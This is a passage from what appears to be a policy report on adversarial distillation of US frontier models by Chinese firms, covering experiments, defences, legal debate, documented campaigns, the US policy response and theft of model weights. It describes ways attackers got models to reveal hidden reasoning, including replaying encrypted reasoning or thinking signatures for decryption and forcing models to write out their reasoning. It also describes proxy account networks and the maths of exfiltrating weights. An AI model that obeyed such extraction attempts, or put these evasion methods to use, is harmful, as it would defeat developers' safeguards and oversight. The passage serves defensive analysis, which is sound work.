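| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on exact traces scored higher in every row. With a budget of only about 16,000 tokens, however, the order reversed on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, where the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps a student that has learned to reason at length does badly when it has to stop early. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the choice of training material. It raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, while using exact traces instead of summaries added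 about 8 points to the final score.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Both experiments compare two distilled students, so they measure the effect of hiding the trace, not how much a student gains from having a teacher. The companies have an interest in the result because they hide the traces and want governments to act against anyone who extracts them, though OpenAI did publish the result that went the other way.

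Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about the value of hiding traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they trained students on data that is easy to get from current APIs and then applied reinforcement learning. The students' reasoning improved as much as with more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. OpenAI still found a gap after reinforcement learning, but it used only a light round and different tasks. If a longer round closes the gap, a well-equipped rival loses little by working from summaries.

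CNAS also argues that these well-funded, technically skilled firms, working in a very competitive market, would be making a remarkable mistake if they ran such campaigns for no benefit. Their behaviour is good evidence that they expect some benefit, but not that they expect a large one. According to Anthropic, distillation costs a fraction of what independent development does, so even a modest gain could justify it.

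### Why a stronger teacher may help less

One might expect the best teacher to produce the best student. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) by training language models of many sizes as teachers and students. They measured each model's loss on text, where a lower figure means better predictions. In simplified form, their law is

$$L_{\text{student}} = L_{\text{teacher}} + G$$

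where $G$ is the part of the teacher's ability that the student fails to reproduce. A larger student, or one with more training text, has a smaller $G$. But $G$ grows when the teacher improves and the student's own resources stay the same, and it can grow faster than the teacher's loss falls.

Some invented numbers show the effect. With a mediocre teacher at a loss of 2.3, a student might end 0.12 higher, at 2.42. With a better teacher at 2.1, the gap might grow to 0.25, but the student would still improve to 2.35. With an excellent teacher at 1.9, the gap might reach 0.50 and leave the student at 2.40, worse than with the 2.1 teacher. Researchers call this problem the capacity gap. Hinton and colleagues saw a hint of it in 2015, when a student shrunk to 30 units per layer learned best at moderate temperatures, which suggests that it did better by ignoring part of the teacher's signal.

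A larger capability lead gives rivals more to copy but also makes copying harder, so it may not always make a model a more attractive target. A company with a weak base model can't keep gaining by switching to each new American model, and at some point has to scale up its own. A company already close to the frontier can make better use of the strongest teacher. So as the target becomes more capable, the gain from distillation may keep rising for strong rivals but level off for weak ones.

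Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists, but only up to a certain amount of computing power spent training the student. If the teacher must be trained first, and for only one student, ordinary training is usually better. An outsider who distils a frontier model benefits because another company has already paid to train the teacher. The advantage should be greatest for firms short of chips, as Chinese developers are under American export controls.

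The law may not fully apply to frontier models. The student models in Busbridge and colleagues' study learned from the teacher's full probabilities and were measured on general text prediction, whereas an API customer buys text and may want a single skill. The capacity gap may also matter less when the teacher is used for grading, because the student doesn't have to imitate the grader.

### Defences and their costs

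The basic defence is to hide the full reasoning trace. Google quickly stopped displaying Gemini's traces, and Lambert suggests in his newsletter, Interconnects, that it did so for fear of distillation. Attackers have responded by manipulating the model into repeating its hidden reasoning where they can read it. In the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators did this without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

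OpenAI now trains its models to recognise and refuse such requests. Separate classifiers check inputs and outputs, including the instructions a model sends to outside software tools. The system ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. A team looks for networks of connected accounts and closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

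OpenAI tested these measures with six AI attackers that saw only what an outside customer would see and adapted their tactics. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original September 2026 protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The success rate for extracting reasoning about the current question fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the defences changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. If the 0.2% rate held in practice, a million attempts would still produce 2,000 traces, compared with 540,000 at the earlier 54.0% rate. The attacker would have far less to train on, and repeated failures should make its accounts easier to spot.

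Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. This estimate describes real traffic, whereas OpenAI's figures come from a test, but only Anthropic can check it. Anthropic also warns that an attacker who collects less data may have moved to a less protected model.

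Some of these protections also burden honest customers. Many applications shorten or edit long conversations as they go, and on the newest OpenAI models this now discards the reasoning that follows the edited part. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which adds expense and delay and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the history, or use its own tool for compressing conversations. Anthropic has also asked some developers to change their software. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, including those its classifier blocks by mistake, though it puts the rate of such mistakes below 0.1%. It also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

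In the critical blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them. A trace is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong, and without it the agent may do damage before anyone notices. O’Shei concedes that traces aren't always reliable, but a summary gives a supervisor less information.

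Some researchers want to leave the reasoning visible and make it bad training material. Li and colleagues' method, DOGe, retrains only the last layer of the teacher, which turns its internal calculations into words. The aim is to maximise

$$P_{\text{teacher}} - \lambda\, P_{\text{student}}$$

where each $P$ is a model's performance and $\lambda$ sets how much the defender cares about harming the student. Since the defender doesn't know who will distil the model, the method uses a group of stand-in students. It pushes the teacher's intermediate reasoning away from what they would predict and keeps the final answer accurate. Li and colleagues report that students learned very badly from the altered text while the teacher stayed as good or improved. Their main illustration uses small models, an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student. The method also makes the reasoning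 harder to follow, so it does nothing for a customer who wants to supervise an agent.

Javaheri and colleagues object more generally that researchers usually test defences of this kind on the student immediately after distillation, although a real attacker would then use reinforcement learning, which can undo the damage. They think looking for patterns across whole batches of requests may be more effective.

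### Is it theft?

American officials and security specialists often call adversarial distillation "theft". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in the law and policy journal Just Security, attributes part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to "theft via distillation". In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The argument for the word is that a rival uses deception to acquire a capability that a developer spent heavily to create, then uses it to compete.

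Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, argues that the law doesn't support calling distillation theft. Distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and American copyright doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Patent law doesn't support the label either, because training on a model's answers doesn't copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, and calling every such breach theft would stretch the word to cover almost anything.

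Sokhansanj's trade secret argument is weaker if distillers can obtain a model's full hidden reasoning. He wrote in July 2026 that this would change the case, but that there was no evidence of it happening. In September OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at hidden reasoning, and more than half of such attacks on GPT-6 Astra worked in the company's own tests. A company that hides its model's reasoning, pays to defend it and loses it to manipulation has a much stronger claim that someone took a secret. Toner also thinks distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

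Distillers may be easier to prosecute for how they get access than for the distillation itself. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, people who misuse access they legitimately have don't generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. Sokhansanj thinks the Act could still apply to someone who returns under a false identity after a company has cut them off. "Fraud" therefore describes the use of disguised accounts better than "theft" does. The term "theft" is most defensible for taking the hidden reasoning.

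The choice of word also affects people who have nothing to do with China. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Academics and makers of open-weight models use the technique too. Sokhansanj fears that treating a model's answers as property would let the largest developers, which trained their own models on other people's work, control what others may learn from those answers.

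## Distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

American companies and officials have publicly accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models. They accused DeepSeek first, in January 2025, and the accusations became far more frequent and detailed in 2026. Nearly all the figures come from the companies whose models were the targets.

### The accusations in order

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, alleged distillation that month, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after the release, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

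In a memo dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models, partly through third-party services that masked where requests came from. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that the memo linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees and mentioned other Chinese developers and university laboratories. At almost the same time, Google disclosed that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces.

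On 23 February, Anthropic published separate counts for the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, which had different aims. MiniMax wanted coding and tool use, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot's requests also covered data analysis, computer use and vision. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller and more unusual. It had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. It also asked Claude for safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from subjects that China censors.

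In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between several routes to American models to avoid detection.

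OpenAI also faced a campaign in July, but disclosed it only on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning data from one conversation with the model, pasted it into another and asked the model to decrypt it into plain text. OpenAI noticed a small amount of this activity on 1 July, saw it peak in the last week of the month and says it had fully disrupted the operation by 28 July. It has since fixed the flaw, which it says also exists in other companies' models.

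Moonshot and DeepSeek used a similar method on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Claude returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's system find the hidden reasoning when the conversation continues. The two companies saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning traces. Alibaba instead added a fixed instruction to every request that forced Claude to write out its reasoning before answering.

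The same report covers seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Zhipu first targeted the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to another American company's leading model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says they chose these models because they judged the safeguards weaker. Security games predict this kind of shift to easier targets, which here meant passing over the more capable Claude model.

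| Accused | Target | Period | Volume | What they sought | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GPT | From about January 2025 | No figure | General capabilities | OpenAI, in TechInformed |
| No company named | Gemini | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning traces | Google, in TechInformed |
| DeepSeek | Claude | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, replies on censored topics | Anthropic |
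| Moonshot | Claude | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Claude | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding agents, tool use | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | Claude | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Coding sessions, grading | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Claude | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million exchanges | Probably as in the next row | Anthropic, in Lawfare |
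| Alibaba | Claude | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, long agentic tasks, software | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Claude | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Reasoning traces | Anthropic |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Claude | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, grading | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | Claude | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Reasoning traces | Anthropic |
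| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | GPT | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | Hidden reasoning | OpenAI, in Johnson |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable | By July 2026 | No figure | Training data for Kimi K3 | White House, in Johnson |
| Six companies | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Late 2024 to mid-2026 | "Billions of tokens" | Reasoning, coding, agents and more | NSA, CISA and FBI |

These figures can't simply be added up, because Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba overlap in May and early June. The combined Alibaba total is somewhere between 151 and 180 million exchanges. The counts also cover periods of different lengths. Moonshot's total for the summer is almost twice DeepSeek's, but it covers 92 days and DeepSeek's covers 14. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000.

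OpenAI's figure of 16,000 prompts and Anthropic's figure in the millions measure different things. OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted one extraction pattern over two days, while Anthropic counted all the traffic it attributed to each company, so the gap doesn't show that distillers prefer Claude to GPT. There is no company count for Grok, and the claim that anyone distilled it rests on the joint advisory.

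### How a request reaches the model

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer that wants to distil Claude therefore needs someone to supply accounts, relay its requests and replace accounts that are banned. Commercial services called transfer stations do all three.

Operators begin a distillation campaign by getting accounts. Anthropic describes operators who open thousands of them with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and who also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. For Alibaba's main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies also paid for premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers,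 which is cheaper than paying for each request.

The transfer station pools these accounts and spreads its customers' requests among them. It can send a request directly to the American company's API, through a cloud provider that also offers the model, or through an aggregator that sells access to many models and strips out information about the user. If one route closes, software moves the traffic to another. Anthropic calls such a network a "hydra cluster". One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic.

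Spreading the work also makes each account look less suspicious. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 each, which would stand out. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If all of them were active, they averaged fewer than six requests a day each, about as many as an ordinary user. The prompts OpenAI caught in late July averaged only four per user. The agencies advise companies to look for accounts that hit their maximum usage immediately, which should catch Alibaba's method far more reliably than Moonshot's.

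A developer can also get a model's answers without sending any prompts. Some transfer stations save their customers' conversations and sell them, and SenseTime bought Claude transcripts that intermediaries had logged. MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data.

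Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' answers, and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude. Most of the replayed traffic came just as a free trial of Xiaomi's model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect material.

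These practices can make the counts overstate or understate distillation. Moonshot answered some customers by forwarding their requests to Claude instead of running its own model, so the 23 million exchanges include some that may never have been used for training. Purchased transcripts can go uncounted because Anthropic sees only the original user's request, which may look innocent. Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime.

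### The joint advisory of September 2026

According to MeriTalk, the three American security agencies published their advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. It is the broadest official account because it covers all four model families and lists the models each company used.

| Company | Stated period | American models listed | Chinese models said to have benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
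| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Grok 4 | V3, R1 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, and Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
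| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 (also in its Codex version), GPT-5 Pro and Mini; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and 4.1 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus | GLM family |

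Claude appears in every row and GPT in all but MiniMax's. Gemini appears in three and Grok in two. DeepSeek's list of capabilities includes legal work, creative writing and tutoring, while StepFun's and MiniMax's are mostly coding. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development and tried to trick it into responding as if it were a MiniMax product.

The DeepSeek entry has a serious problem with dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the American models on the list existed.

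| Models on DeepSeek's list | Release | Early enough for the original V3 and R1? | Inside the stated period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 August, 7 August and 29 September 2025 | No | No |

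Eight of the twelve models came out after R1. "GPT-4 Nano" is probably a ninth, because OpenAI never sold a model under exactly that name and its first "nano" model, GPT-4.1 nano, came out in April 2025. "GPT-4 Mini" could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. DeepSeek kept improving both models under the same names, releasing a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 at the end of the year. If "R1 and V3" means the whole series, DeepSeek could have used the later American models for later versions. But three models still fall outside the period the agencies give. For example, nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025.

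Other entries also look careless. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so it could have used Gemini 3 Pro's outputs only to train a later version of M2. Moonshot's list counts one Google model twice, because Nano Banana is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone build on it. Perhaps the agencies copied model names from logs or software settings without checking each one against the periods in the text.

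This weakens the claim that American frontier models explain R1, the model that surprised the world in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model at the time and the obvious one for a rival to distill, but it isn't on the list. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available to it in late 2024, and it had a motive to do so.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That criticism is fair when applied to people who quoted the figure as the model's total cost, but DeepSeek's technical report said the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

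### Who was behind the campaigns

Anthropic gives the most specific reasons for its attributions. In February it said it had matched internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's product plans. This is the right kind of evidence because customers can share a transfer station, which makes an account alone a poor guide to who is using it. Anthropic found, for example, that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

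OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it didn't know whether all of the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, citing security. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about Kimi K3 either.

The claim about Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has published. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. Anthropic, which makes Fable, describes the campaigns since February as attacks on its Opus-class models, and says that the vast majority of the customer requests it caught Moonshot relaying in one ten-day period went to Opus. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but so far the government's own statement is the only support for the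 claim that Kimi K3 was trained on Fable data.

The agencies seem to have had sources beyond Anthropic. They name StepFun, which Anthropic's September report does not, and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which it does name. The two documents' agreement on the other five companies is therefore some corroboration, although the agencies may have got much of their information from Anthropic and its competitors.

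The advisory is cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. The advisory doesn't say which part of the government knew, or when, and it doesn't claim that the government ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results. Awareness alone would not make the companies' conduct attributable to the state under international law. Press coverage often loses this distinction. The White House memorandum of April 2026, as quoted by CNAS (2026), accused "foreign entities, principally based in China", but Axios (2026) headlined its article *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

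One of Anthropic's findings casts doubt on the idea that Beijing closely supervised this work. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded requests to Claude from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage of one person from cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a police case-management system. A government that directed the campaigns would hardly have wanted this material on an American company's servers. Beijing may have known about distillation in general but not about the forwarding, which would be compatible with the agencies' claim but not with tight control.

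Beijing has publicly rejected the charges as smears, while the accused companies have mostly said nothing. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the September report. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's questions about Kimi K3 before his article appeared. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies facing possible sanctions have legal reasons not to comment. In a May 2026 analysis, Fudan University (2026) referred to "so-called" adversarial distillation and objected that American companies were presenting a widely accepted industry technique as intellectual property theft. This answers the charge that distillation is wrong in itself, but it does not explain the fake identities and stolen payment cards.

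The closest thing to confirmation from the Chinese side comes from anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI relied on distillation enough that these safeguards helped delay a model with roughly three trillion parameters. But this is one person's account, and a company running late may prefer to blame American countermeasures.

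### The American response

The White House acted first through a memorandum, NSTM-4, which Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026. The passage that ASIS International quotes describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to expose proprietary information. Kratsios added that distillation could remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers neutral. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the memorandum treats foreign extraction as a national security threat and describes existing computer fraud and trade secret laws as inadequate against it.

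Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require the government to assess foreign extraction attacks and publish a list of the attackers. It would also authorise the government to sanction them and add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031. The official purpose in U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers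 only closed-source, American-owned models, so the bill would not apply to a company that distilled the open-weight GPT-oss-20b.

何 reports two objections to the bill. The first is that it relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, so a federal penalty could depend on private terms that the company can rewrite whenever it likes. Critics would rather define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The second is that the public list requires too little evidence and may depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. The critics want the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each accusation. The errors in the advisory's DeepSeek entry show why that would be useful.

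The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the federal government should pass it. By then members of both parties had proposed a milder measure that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Two House committees are also investigating distillation as part of a wider inquiry into Chinese models in American products.

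The joint advisory, which has no legal force, recommends that companies improve detection, share more information and, more unusually, "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers so that the stolen text is worth less. Used well, this would waste a distiller's money without alerting it. But an honest customer whom the system wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of finding out, whereas a customer whose request is blocked can complain.

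The United States has not imposed sanctions over distillation. The possibility concerned China enough that state media carried China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) in July. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the United States had put no company on the Entity List for distilling models. On 24 November the Commerce Department added Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed to the list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) says they were added because they might divert advanced chips, and does not mention distillation. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the decision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over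 its Megaspeed ties*.

Adding a company to the Entity List may not achieve much, because a company that already gets access through false identities loses little when its real name is listed. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, when the Commerce Department accused it of helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says it was still running a large distillation campaign in the summer of 2026.

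Restricting chips may do more, because a distiller still needs computing power to train the student model. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has used licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, and that GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. The rule arrived just as Anthropic and OpenAI were tightening their defences, so it will be hard to tell whether the rule or those defences caused any slowdown in Chinese AI.

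## Stealing weights and trade secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capability, not just the part distillation can transfer, and escapes every control the developer has over ordinary customers. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and can study the weights for clues to how the developer built the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on this threat, lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens, or roughly 150 billion words. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

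RAND's list leaves out a few obstacles to using stolen weights. A file of several terabytes doesn't fit in the memory of any single AI chip, so the thief has to link dozens of chips and needs engineers who can split the model across them. A rival AI company has such people, but a criminal gang may not. Running costs also rise when a model reasons at length, which is why Ord doubts that stolen weights will keep gaining value. And the thief gets only one version, while the developer keeps improving the model.

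### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 people for the framework. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, twelve were security specialists from government and industry, and the rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, in nine categories ranging from outdated software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. They included a method if they found evidence that it had been used in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public.

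The experts rated how feasible each method would be for five types of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) to match each type.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login and regular updates |
| Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
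| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but starts with access) | SL3: tight control over who can reach the weights, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| Leading state hackers, standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
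| Leading states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

Under the payoff model from earlier, if stolen weights would save a state $300 million, a standard $10 million operation is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 3%. A billion-dollar operation would never be worthwhile for those savings, because the state could build a model for less. It would make sense only for something the state couldn't buy, such as a military advantage. However, RAND warns that one more operation costs a state much less than these totals suggest, because the state already has the staff and tools. The top countries can run more than 100 standard operations a year.

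RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products couldn't protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But its experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, so the ratings for those attackers are averages of very different opinions. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

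They also assume the attacker is a foreign state. RAND expects companies to find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services run domestic operations.

### How long a theft takes

The sheer size of the weights gives defenders an advantage. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights, so a thief has to transfer the file slowly or risk setting off an alarm. The minimum time in days is

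$$T = \frac{8S}{86{,}400\,R}$$

where $S$ is the size of the file in bytes and $R$ is the permitted rate in bits per second. The table applies this to a file of five terabytes. The rates are invented, and so is the assumption that the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day.

| Permitted rate | Time needed | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 11 hours | 98% |
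| 100 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 79% |
| 10 megabits per second | 46 days | 9% |
| 1 megabit per second | 463 days | Almost zero |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compressing a model's weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days.

A limit on network traffic also does not stop someone who walks out with a hard drive. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. Some thought they were extremely useful and did not harm customers, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

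Larger weight files take longer to steal, so if better models have larger files, capability could make theft harder in this one respect. It would not if developers improve a model by giving it more time to reason, because the file stays the same size.

### Security that rises with capability

Some developers have written policies that require stronger security as their models become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

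Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that every developer guard against opportunistic theft of the weights of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, for one that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, and for one that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

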